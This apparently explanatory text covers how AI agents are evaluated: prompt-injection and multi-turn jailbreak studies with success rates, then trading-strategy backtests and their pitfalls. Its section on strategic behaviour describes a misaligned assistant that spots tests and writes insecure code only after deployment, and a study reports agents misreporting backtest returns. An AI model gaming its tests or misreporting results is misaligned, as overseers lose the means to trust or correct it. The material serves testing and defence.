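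Most tests miss attacks that build up slowly across sessions. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that covers them. Chu classified the papers alone, so the exact counts are uncertain. The gap is easy to understand, though, because a test that wipes the agent's memory after each scenario can't detect an attack that relies on memory from earlier ones.

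### Counting successes

There are two common ways to calculate an attack success rate:

rate per attempt = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

rate within k attempts = share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so even a low success rate per attempt can give them a high chance of succeeding eventually. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 2%, this is 18% for ten attempts and 87% for 100.

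Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks work 4% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the rest. The average is still 2% per attempt, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a scenario succeeds is 49%, not the 87% it would be if attempts were independent, because extra attempts don't help in the safe half. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports differences this large in a test of a small open model. A standard attacker made 50 attempts in each of 21 scenarios. It succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% of the time in nine, including three where it never succeeded.

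Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who finds out why the first ten attempts failed has a better chance with the eleventh, and one who finds something that works can repeat it. The formula can therefore overestimate or underestimate the attacker's chance of success, so it is safer to give the attacker k attempts in each scenario and count the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

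### The 2025 competition

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the company Gray Swan AI ran a public red-teaming competition, in which people try to make AI systems misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and several AI companies sponsored it. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 participants competed for more than $170,000 in prizes by attacking 22 language models in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and the attacker had to obtain another patient's data. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded, and they succeeded repeatedly against every model.

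Those totals give a success rate of 3.4% per attempt. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* (2025) reported that attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time. That is the overall figure in a table in the paper, which also gives 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. The paper defines the success rate as successful interactions divided by user sessions, so it isn't a rate per attempt. If the 12.7% is all successes divided by all sessions, there were about 490,000 sessions, averaging three or four attempts each.

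Even that definition doesn't fully explain the 12.7% figure, because the paper's chart shows success rates of 1.5% to 6.7% for individual models, and their average can't be that high. The chart is consistent with the 3.4% rate per attempt, so the paper seems to use one name for two different measures.

Neither figure measures the chance that a persistent attacker gets through. The organisers came closer to measuring that when they tried 4,700 successful attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. One attack per scenario broke each model in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and ten attacks per scenario broke most models in close to 100%. These attacks had already worked at least once, so the experiment shows how well existing attacks transfer to other models but gives little evidence about how hard it is to find a new one.

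Attacks also carried over between tasks. One template, with only the harmful request changed, worked for 58% of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Once someone finds such a template, anyone's later attempts are much more likely to succeed than the average success rate would imply. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but a tester today would face the same counting problems.

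### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The easiest adversarial test to run replays a fixed set of attacks that worked on earlier systems. This can mislead, because a system that resists old attacks may still fail against new ones. The Go programs beat an old attacker and then lost to a new one, and Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in defences for language models. They retested 12 published defences with attackers who adapted to each one. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

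One of the researchers' automated attackers had a language model rewrite promising attacks, tried the new versions on the target, and kept the ones that came closest to working. Another used reinforcement learning. They also held an online contest with more than 500 people.

Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text for the model, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. On AgentDojo, a public set of simulated everyday tasks, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, whereas the rewriting attacker succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the rewriting attacker. The most resistant of the four filters tested still let through 71% of the attacks.

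Each defence faced the tests that its own developers had used, so the results don't rank the 12 defences against each other. They do show that resisting fixed attacks was almost no evidence of safety against someone who adapts. People also remained useful as attackers. On a selected group of scenarios, the rewriting attacker succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together broke every scenario. The humans had an advantage, because hundreds of them made many attempts each.

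### Attacks spread over a conversation

Some users attack an AI agent by splitting a harmful request into steps that look innocent. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against this attack with a system called STING. One language model invents a harmless-looking character and a plan with several stages. Another plays that character and changes its approach when the agent refuses. Two more judge whether the agent has refused and whether it has completed the current stage.

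The researchers used 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways, and scored how much of the task the agent carried out, from 0 to 100. They compared STING with a single direct request and with X-Teaming, an older method designed for chatbots:

| Model | Single request | STING, up to 5 plans | STING, up to 10 plans | X-Teaming, up to 5 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 27.0 |
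| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 2.2 |

Scores roughly doubled for three of the five models. For Gemini 3 Flash, the increase is within the margin of error. STING's score for each task is the best result from up to ten plans, each with up to ten turns, so some of the gain probably comes from having more chances.

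X-Teaming had more chances and more turns but still did worse than a single request, so these aren't enough by themselves. Its attacks were designed to make a chatbot say something harmful, whereas an agent has to use its tools correctly to complete a harmful task. A tester who used only X-Teaming could have wrongly concluded that conversation makes these agents safer.

Talokar and colleagues also recorded how many plans it took to break each agent. They add up the results at each budget to get a single number:

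restricted mean jailbreak discovery = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(S)

The score is the sum of D(s) for every budget s from 1 to the largest budget, S, where D(s) is the share of tasks on which at least one of the first s plans has succeeded. Suppose ten plans break each of two agents on 60% of the tasks. If every success against the first agent comes with the first plan, its score is 10 × 0.6 = 6. If every success against the second comes with the tenth plan, its score is 0.6. Both agents have the same success rate within ten plans, but an attacker with time for only one plan would break the first agent on 60% of the tasks and the second on none.

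### Training on repetitive attacks

Developers often train an agent on the attacks they find so that it learns to resist them. He and colleagues found a case where a larger collection of attacks apparently didn't provide better protection. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on a small model, Qwen3-4B, in 560 practice tasks. PISmith found successful attacks for 69% of the tasks, 7,132 in total. RL-Hammer found them for 33%, 4,282 in total.

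The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection, using reinforcement learning, and tested both copies on 40 other tasks with three attack methods not used in training either copy. They reported the success rate of whichever method did best, which was 47.5% against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% against the other.

That is a difference of eight tasks, 19 against 11. If the tasks were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about four, so it could be due to chance. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different training method and a different model. The larger collection did worse in three of the four comparisons, but two of those gaps were only one and two tasks, and it did better by one task in the fourth. Help Net Security reports that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken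 an unprotected Qwen3-4B on them, so the rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary tasks.

He and his colleagues think the larger collection was repetitive. An automated attacker rewarded for each success gains little by looking for a new trick once it has one that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished. Both attackers had a feature to encourage variety, but it measured differences in wording, so an attacker could satisfy it by rephrasing the same trick. When the researchers sorted the attacks by technique, neither collection added many new techniques after the early stages. A language model did some of that sorting, and the researchers haven't checked its judgements against people's.

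*AutoPI* (2026) cites a similar result from other research, in which training on attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. It also describes an early version of an Anthropic model that had learned to recognise injections in tool results but became more likely to obey instructions planted in text a user pasted in. A test limited to tool results would have shown only the improvement. *AutoPI* therefore recommends reporting the success rate together with the techniques the test covers.

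### What a failed search proves

When He and colleagues trained agents on a more varied collection, attackers with about 250 attempts per task broke zero to four of the 40 test tasks, depending on the model and the attack. If an attacker broke none of 40 independent tasks, we could be 95% confident that its true success rate was below about 7%. This limit applies only to the same attacker with the same budget on similar tasks. The attacking model was small, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker with a larger budget might break more tasks.

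No similar calculation covers attackers in general, because nobody can draw a random sample of all possible attacks. An evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it. Similarly, a trained opponent's winnings in a game are only a lower bound on exploitability. Cryptographers can sometimes argue that breaking a code would take more computing power than anyone has, but no comparable argument exists for these defences. Nasr and colleagues say that a defence shouldn't count as secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

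A failed search for attacks is stronger evidence that a defence works if the attacker was capable of succeeding. MELON is a defence that runs the agent twice and compares its actions. Nasr and colleagues' attack on it worked 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker had a full description. Testers can also run the same attacker on an undefended version of the agent. If the attacker fails there too, its failure against the defended version is no evidence that the defence works.

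An insurer could then say, for example, "An attacker who knew our filter and had 250 letters per scenario obtained no payment in any of 40 scenarios, but obtained payment in 31 of them when we turned the filter off." A better attacker might still succeed, but the insurer would know that the filter stops the kind of attacker it tested.

### Are test attackers realistic?

In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues criticised research on image classifiers for studying attackers that few real systems would face. Much of that research limited the attacker to changes too small for a person to notice. Real attackers seldom have to keep to such a limit and often have easier ways to get what they want. On this view, a defence can do well in these studies without making anyone safer.

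The same criticism applies to some tests of agents. Nasr and colleagues gave their rewriting attacker the confidence scores of the filters it was trying to evade, which a claimant would never see. They also assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. Real attacks can be crude. Tanya Petersen, writing for EPFL in 2026, reports that Meta admitted people had used simple social engineering to get its AI support assistant to give them access to Instagram accounts. A company that spends its whole security budget defending against sophisticated attacks could miss one that simple.

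Nasr and colleagues reply that their tests are meant to find out whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Computer security experts have long assumed that attackers know how a system is built, because otherwise a defence may be safe only until someone learns how it works. The cost of finding an attack also matters less if other people can reuse it. If a search costs 20,000 and finds a letter that gets 450 from the insurer each time, the attacker recovers the cost after 45 claims. The templates from the 2025 competition show that attacks can be reused in this way.

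The objection holds against treating a strong attacker's success rate as a forecast. A 95% success rate in the laboratory doesn't mean that 95% of fraudulent letters will work, since most of their writers will be less skilled. Nasr and colleagues think filters are worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. But a weakness still exists even if the attacker who found it was unrealistic, and the insurer needs to know about it. It makes sense to test with a plausible attacker who has few resources as well as a strong one. How many people will attack is a separate matter that depends on what they stand to gain.

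### When the tested system games the test

All of these tests assume that the agent doesn't adapt to them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an advanced AI system may respond to being tested by behaving well in the test and differently afterwards. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this when their software detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. People had written that software to cheat, but selection can produce the same result without anyone intending it. In one experiment with simulated organisms, researchers removed those that reproduced too fast during test periods. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly in the tests and fast the rest of the time.

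Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simplified game. A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests, then uses it 10,000 times only if it never writes insecure code in them. There is a 50% chance the assistant is misaligned, which here means it prefers to write insecure code once it is in use. An aligned assistant never writes insecure code.

The simplest analysis assumes that a misaligned assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time, whatever the circumstances. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record is nearly conclusive evidence that the assistant is not misaligned. But if a misaligned assistant can recognise tests, it will pass them all and write insecure code every time afterwards. A clean record then leaves the chance of misalignment at its initial 50%.

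Now suppose the assistant can't distinguish tests from real use. It has to choose one probability p of writing insecure code and apply it everywhere. If it gains 1 from each piece of insecure code in real use and nothing otherwise, its expected gain is:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p

The first part is its chance of passing, and the second is what it gains if it passes. The best choice is p = 1/1,001. The assistant then has about a 37% chance of passing, and if it does, it will write about ten pieces of insecure code in 10,000 uses. The tests will probably catch a misaligned assistant, and they force it to behave well nearly all the time. But a clean record reduces the chance of misalignment only from 50% to about 27%.

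In this version, running more tests makes the assistant more cautious. With 10,000 tests its chance of passing is still about 37%, but it will write only about one piece of insecure code afterwards. That benefit can disappear if real use sometimes gives itself away. Suppose one real task in 100 contains something that could never appear in a test, and the tests contain no such clues. The assistant does best by behaving well whenever it is unsure and writing insecure code only when it sees the clue:

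| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Insecure code in 10,000 uses if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Has a fixed 1% rate | 0.004% | 100 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 10,000 |
| Can't distinguish tests from use | 37% | 10 |
| Recognises 1% of real tasks | 100% | 100 |

In the last row, extra tests of the same kind would never catch it.

These numbers depend heavily on the payoffs. Under Kovařík and colleagues' general formula, an assistant that can't recognise tests will never write insecure code if it values each secure piece in real use at even a thousandth as much as an insecure one, because it would have too much to lose by failing a test. The researchers describe their models as basic illustrations and warn against applying the results directly to real systems. They also assume that the company can recognise insecure code. If the assistant can do harm that looks like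 an honest mistake or goes unnoticed, it can do so in the tests as well.

How much this matters depends on whether AI systems can recognise tests and have any reason to exploit that. When Kovařík and colleagues wrote most of their paper, before May 2025, they knew of deception by AI systems only in simulated settings, and models' scores on tests of situational awareness were unimpressive. In individual cases, though, a model's reasoning had already included a statement that it was probably being tested. Kovařík and colleagues object to waiting for stronger evidence before changing how companies test, because successful deception might not leave any. Others expect developers to make tests indistinguishable from real use, or to detect deception by examining a model's internal workings. Kovařík and colleagues consider it an open question whether either approach will work, since a more capable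 model may also get better at spotting tests and evading inspection.

An insurer can at least look for clues that would reveal which claims are tests. It could mix test claims with recent real ones and train a separate model to tell them apart. If that model succeeds, perhaps because the test claims all have round amounts or invented postcodes, the claims agent might too. If it fails, a more capable model might still find a difference, as with any failed search.

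## Overfitting to past behaviour

A company usually has years of records, so it can take some of its test cases from them. In a backtest, testers replay those records and calculate what a new policy would have earned or lost. An insurer can run a new screen on last year's claims, and a trading firm can run a new strategy on twenty years of share prices in an afternoon.

A policy can do well in a backtest and badly afterwards for three reasons. The testers may have tried many versions and kept one that scored best by chance. The test may have included information that only became available later. People may have changed their behaviour once the policy was in use. A check for one of these problems will usually miss the other two. Trading has the most developed checks, partly because price records are long and easy to obtain.

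### The Sharpe ratio

A high return may only mean that a strategy took large risks, so traders usually compare strategies by the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on a risk-free investment) ÷ standard deviation of returns

Suppose a strategy returns 10% a year on average while Treasury bills pay 4%, and its yearly returns have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Its Sharpe ratio is (10 − 4) ÷ 12 = 0.5.

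A few years of data give only a rough estimate of a strategy's yearly Sharpe ratio. Its standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, or 0.5 for a four-year backtest. A strategy with no skill has about a 2% chance of showing a ratio of 1 or more in a backtest of that length. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years of data before its expected result is two standard errors above zero.

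### The best of many trials

That 2% chance applies to one strategy. If a firm tests 100 strategies, none with any skill, it should expect about two of them to reach 1, and it will naturally look at the best one. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed comparing the winner with the ratio that the best of N skill-less trials would be expected to reach:

threshold = s × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

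Here s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The constants are γ ≈ 0.577 and e ≈ 2.718. For 100 trials, the part in square brackets is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53, so the best trial should land about two and a half standard deviations above the mean. If the trials differ only by luck over four years, s is 0.5:

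| Trials | Standard deviations above the mean | Expected best Sharpe ratio over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.63 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.93 |

Going from 100 trials to 10,000 raises the threshold by only about half, so a large search can still find something real. The serious mistake is to treat the best of 100 trials as if it were the only one run.

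The deflated Sharpe ratio converts the gap between the winner and the threshold into a number between 0 and 1:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(observed ratio − threshold) × √(T − 1) ÷ A]

T is the number of returns, and both ratios are per period (per day for daily returns). Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The term A corrects for lopsided returns and for more extreme returns than a normal distribution would produce. It is close to 1 for the daily returns of an ordinary strategy. Testers usually require a result of at least 0.95.

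Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, applied this to an AI agent that searches for trading strategies. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and nobody seems to have repeated the work yet. The agent, based on GPT-4.1, proposed 100 strategies for trading 453 large American stocks. The system counted 102 trials and tested them on prices from 2017 to 2021. The best strategy, which bet against recent price moves and took trading volume into account, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts.

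The threshold for 102 trials was 1.21. With yearly ratios and five years of data, the formula gives roughly (1.69 − 1.21) × √5 = 1.07. Φ(1.07) is 0.86, so the strategy failed. From 2022 to 2025, which the search had not used, the strategy's ratio was 0.18. It gained 4.7% over those four years, while holding all the stocks gained 40.8%.

The 95% confidence interval for the later ratio is −0.80 to 1.14, so the strategy could still be as good as the market, but 1.69 was almost certainly too high. When Gencay repeated the search with Claude Sonnet 5, the best strategy's ratio fell from 0.44 to −0.33.

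The deflated test may reject too many strategies. In five shorter searches with 18 trials each, every winner failed the test but made money in the later years, with ratios between 0.59 and 0.70. A well-known trend-following strategy gained 55% over nine later years, which still wasn't enough to rule out luck. A failed test therefore means that the evidence is too weak to establish skill, not that the strategy has none. But the five winners did only about as well as holding all the stocks, which had a ratio of 0.60, so a firm that ignored those winners would have lost very little.

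A strategy chosen before anyone sees its results needs no such allowance for selection. If the agent had proposed only that strategy, a ratio of 1.69 over five years would have passed easily. This makes it tempting to undercount trials. Gencay also tested a human trader's rules for trading gold and counted them as one trial, which leaves out any others the trader tried and abandoned. The rules gained 34% in the decade in which the trader developed them and lost 13% over the next nine years.

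### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017) argue in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* that the obvious way to catch a strategy that won by luck, setting aside some years for a final test, tends to be unreliable for investments. The reserved years are a single stretch of history, which may happen to suit the winner. Testers who don't like the result can also adjust the strategy and try again, which makes the reserved years part of the search.

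Their alternative uses the same data many times. In the version Gencay used, the tester:

1. divides the period into 16 blocks and picks eight of them
2. finds the strategy with the best result in those eight blocks
3. ranks that strategy against all the others in the remaining eight blocks
4. repeats this for all 12,870 ways of picking eight blocks out of 16.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the winner ranks no better than the median in the other half. If the strategies differ only by luck, it should be about 50%. For Gencay's agent, in a search over 39 funds that hold shares, bonds, gold and other assets, it was 80%, calculated before anyone looked at the later years. The winner's Sharpe ratio then fell from 0.37 to −0.23.

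However, the measure depends only on rank, so a strategy can pass by being the least bad of a poor set. The best of the agent's 102 trials had an overfitting probability of only 1%. Most of the other candidates lost money, so the winner still ranked above them after losing nearly all its profit. This failure was visible in the deflated Sharpe ratio and the results from later years, but not in the ranking test.

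### Counting the trials

Both methods need a record of everything the testers tried. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues complain that analysts rarely report how many configurations they tested, so an investor can't tell how likely it is that the reported one did well by chance.

The number of trials to count depends on what the testers were free to choose. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four prompts and three memory settings, which make 12 configurations. Running each five times gives 60 results. A tester who picks the configuration with the best average is choosing among 12 options, while one who picks the best single run is choosing among 60. Those 60 results aren't fully independent, because similar prompts mostly lead to the same trades, so the effective number of trials is a matter of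 judgement. Testers must also record failures, changes made after seeing results, and the decision about when to stop.

Counting backtests is both more important and easier when an agent searches for strategies by itself. The agent can run dozens of backtests before its owner sees one result, but it can also log each of them automatically. Gencay's agent could test a strategy only through a tool that added every test to the count.

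FinMem, an early trading agent with a layered memory, shows how fragile a reported result can be. Xu and colleagues note that its developers chose the risk setting that gave the highest return in the test period. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, report that FinMem's 23% gain on Microsoft shares became a 22% loss when other researchers used a slightly different period and included trading costs. Because the researchers changed both at once, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the reversal.

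The same arithmetic applies outside trading. Suppose an insurer tries 20 versions of its screen on the same 1,000 claims, and every version has a true accuracy of 95%. The standard error of each score is about 0.7 percentage points. If the versions make independent errors, the best of the 20 will score about 96.3%, and the insurer will think it has cut errors by a quarter. The simplest remedy is to test the best-scoring version once on claims that were not used to build or compare any of the versions.

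### Information from the future

None of these corrections detects leakage. Gencay demonstrated this by giving one strategy each stock's return for the following day. In the first five years, it had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00, the highest possible. Reserving the later years for testing didn't reveal the leakage either, because the strategy had the next day's returns in those years too. Its Sharpe ratio rose to 51.5.

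A ratio of 35 should make anyone suspicious, but a smaller leak might raise a ratio from 0.5 to 1.5, which looks like skill. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, found a realistic example in the way many backtests match news to prices. A headline that appears at 16:05 has the same date as the closing price at 16:00, so a backtest that matches them by date lets the strategy trade at 16:00 on news that came out five minutes later.

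Wang tested a simple rule on 2026 data, buying a stock for one day after good earnings news and betting against it after bad news. When Wang matched headlines by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When Wang instead hid each headline until its publication time and traded at the next morning's opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade. The 178 headlines published after the market closed accounted for the difference.

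The choice of what to test can also leak information. Wang's benchmark uses 56 of today's largest American companies. Holding equal amounts of each would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Nobody in January 2020 could have known which companies would be among the largest in 2026. An insurer would make a similar mistake if it tested a screen only on current customers, because that would leave out anyone who committed fraud and vanished.

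Testers can check for leakage directly. In Wang's check, they copy the market data, replace every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, and replay the agent's recorded decisions on the copy. If anything the system showed the agent up to that day changes, later information was leaking through.

Wang tested this check by planting four kinds of leak in 12 recorded runs. The first version missed 12 of the 48 leaks. The agents made decisions only every fifth trading day, and in the 2026 runs none of the chosen days was a decision day, so the check missed leaks that lasted a single day. When Wang moved the chosen days to the agents' decision days, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms. An insurer could run the same check by scrambling every claims-file entry dated after the decision and confirming that the system's input stays the same. It should also plant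 an investigator's later note in a few files to make sure the check catches it.

AI agents now build backtests themselves, and they make these mistakes too. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) had four coding agents find data online and test a strategy for a simulated investor who revealed details only when asked. The agent tested the strategy the investor wanted in 25 of 120 sessions. In 11 of those, it either used data from after the agreed cutoff date or let simulated trades depend on later information. In the other 14, its list of trades didn't reproduce the returns it reported. The simulated investor was satisfied in 23% of all sessions, which included some with a model that had no tools. Automatic checks found a serious fault in every session that satisfied the investor.

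### Outcomes that a model remembers

Language models create a kind of leakage that checking the input cannot detect. A model's training text may report that a company's shares tripled in 2023. If testers then ask the model to trade those shares in a 2023 backtest, it may have memorised the result.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared how five published trading agents performed before and after October 2023, the training cutoff of GPT-4o, which all five used. It tested them on two half-year periods, one in 2021 and one in 2024, in which the market rose by similar amounts (13.8% and 13.4%). The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later period, and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower.

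Xu and colleagues object that market conditions also change between two periods, so a fall in performance alone doesn't show that memory is the cause. The researchers matched the overall rise of the market but not, for example, how much prices swung or which shares led the rise. The periods are also short. Over half a year, the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is about 1.4, so a big drop could happen by chance. All five agents did worse, but they used the same model in the same two periods, so one unlucky period could have hurt them all.

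Li and colleagues have more direct evidence that models remember past prices and events. Three leading models of early 2025 scored between 85% and 93% on 2,000 questions about them, depending on the type of question. In another test, the researchers altered the news, prices and indicators that the agents received, and 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. The agents may have been relying on memory, or they may have paid little attention to their input for some other reason. The researchers were also promoting their own remedy, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

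Remembering a period doesn't always help a model trade in it. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved in 20-day windows of 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which could be chance. Yet its forecasts for 2022 were no better when it saw the companies' real names than when the names were disguised. Across the models, the main effect of seeing real names was that agents held more shares.

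Wang's agents traded once a week under one set of instructions, so the result may not hold for other agents or tasks. But it suggests that testers should measure memory and its effect separately. They have several ways to limit the effect, each with a drawback:

- Testing only on dates after the training cutoff leaves little data, and the developer's stated cutoff may be hard to verify.
- Disguising names and dates leaves clues, such as a market that falls by a third in five weeks.
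- Asking the model what it remembers can show that it knows something, but as Xu and colleagues point out, a wrong answer to one question doesn't show that the information is absent.
- Using a model trained only on text from before the test period avoids the problem if the dates of the texts are reliable, but the company then isn't testing the model it plans to use.

### A backtest with these controls

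Wang's main experiment combined most of these precautions. In 91 runs, six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta traded through a rising market in 2026, a falling one in 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Wang then separated out the part of each return that the agent would have earned just by holding the market and broad groups of shares, such as fast-growing companies. The rest, which traders call alpha, might reflect skill.

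Chance could explain the alpha in all 91 runs. In the median run, the market and the broad groups accounted for 78% of the return. The agents' trades were about as good as buying or selling a random stock from the same industry on the same day.

A single run could have detected an alpha only if it was very large, roughly 14% a year. The average over all runs is more informative: −2.3% a year, with a confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so agents of this kind are unlikely to have had much skill on average. The study has a single author and used small and mid-size models that read only public prices and news. A larger model or one with private information might do better.

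The runs also show that one backtest can establish little. Two runs of the same model on the same days, differing only in the random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

Few published studies report enough to rule out these problems. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 papers on trading with language models. None fully documented when each piece of information became available, what the model might have memorized, how the researchers chose the assets, how much trading cost, or how they allowed for selection. None calculated a deflated Sharpe ratio or a probability of overfitting, and readers can't calculate either from the averages in the papers. Only a few reported results for more than one kind of market (four according to the review's text, six according to its table). The reviewers picked the papers by hand,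 so these counts don't describe the whole field. A gap in reporting also doesn't prove that a result is wrong.

### When the policy changes behaviour

Even a backtest with no selection or leakage assumes that everyone else would have acted the same way under the new policy. This is nearly true for a small trader. Wang's benchmark estimates how far an order moves the price by multiplying the stock's typical daily move by the square root of the order's share of the day's trading. If a stock typically moves 2% a day and an order makes up 1% of the trading, the order costs an extra 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%. A formula like this accounts for the size of the order, but not for rivals who learn to recognise the strategy and trade ahead of it.

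In a 1976 paper on how governments evaluate economic policy, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern estimated under one policy is an unreliable guide to what will happen under another. This is now known as the Lucas critique. For example, economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas pointed out that the relationship depended on what people expected. If a government deliberately keeps inflation high, workers and firms will come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and the benefit for employment may disappear.

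Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the problem a mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it predicts, as when a navigation app sends so many drivers to a clear road that it becomes congested. (Strategic classification is a special case.) The usual expected loss holds the data fixed. They replace it with:

performative loss of a policy = its expected loss on the cases that arise when that policy is in use

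Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a month. Checking a claim costs 60 and always reveals fraud, and paying a fraudulent claim costs 5,000. Four people a month will try fraud whatever the insurer does. Another 96 will try it only if the insurer checks fewer than half of its claims. The insurer currently checks every claim, so its records show four frauds a month.

| Share of claims checked | Loss when replaying current records | Loss once the policy is in use |
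|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| Half, at random | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| All | 60,000 | 60,000 |

Checking nothing scores best in the backtest but is by far the worst choice in practice. Checking half is best because it deters the 96 opportunists at half the cost of checking everything.

Updating the policy on new data doesn't solve this. Once the insurer stops checking, it records 100 frauds a month. It replays those records and finds that checking nothing loses 500,000, checking half loses 280,000 and checking everything loses 60,000, so it goes back to checking everything. Fraud falls to four cases, checking nothing looks best again on the new records, and the cycle repeats. The insurer never chooses to check half, because that doesn't look best on either set of records.

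Perdomo and colleagues call a policy stable if it is the best one for the data it produces. They proved that if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to the policy, repeated retraining leads to a stable policy that is close to the best policy overall. The insurer's case does not meet those conditions, because a tiny change around the halfway point brings in or drives away 96 frauds. Where people respond more gradually, retraining may work well enough.

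### What logs can and can't reveal

Logs are incomplete even when nobody changes their behaviour in response to the policy, because they record results only for the actions the old system took. If an insurer rejected a claim without investigating, it may never learn whether the claim was honest.

Random choices in the old policy can fill this gap. Suppose the insurer checks 10% of its claims at random and pays the rest. To estimate the loss from checking every claim, it can use the claims it happened to check and count each one ten times. The general method, known as inverse propensity weighting, is:

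estimated loss = average over all logged cases of (loss ÷ probability of the logged action if the new policy would act the same way, and 0 otherwise)

If the insurer checked 100 of 1,000 claims at a cost of 60 each, the estimated cost of checking all of them is 100 × 60 ÷ 0.1 = 60,000. The method doesn't work if the old policy never took the action, because there are no cases to weight. If the action was rare, the estimates are erratic because they depend mostly on a few heavily weighted cases.

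Weighting corrects for actions that the old policy seldom took, but not for the way a new policy would change which claims people send. All 96 opportunists are active when the insurer checks 10% of claims. An estimate from those logs would therefore put the loss from checking half the claims at 280,000 a month, when it would really be 40,000. Ten times as many records would only make the insurer more confident in the wrong figure.

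### Observing the response

To learn how people respond, a company has to try the policy on them or on a model of them. The most direct way is to switch to the new policy and watch. This captures every kind of response, but also the effects of everything else that changes at the same time. If fraud doubles in the month when the insurer reduces its checks, the cause could be the policy or a recession. People may also take months to notice the change, and those who would exploit it may never notice a small live trial.

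A test in a live market doesn't necessarily show how other traders would respond either. Xu and colleagues describe LiveTradeBench, in which agents decide using prices as they arrive but trade only a simulated portfolio. Because the test runs in real time, no future information can leak in. But the orders never reach the market, so other traders can't react to them. Live tests also can't be repeated. As Wang points out, a model released next year can't trade on the same days as current models.

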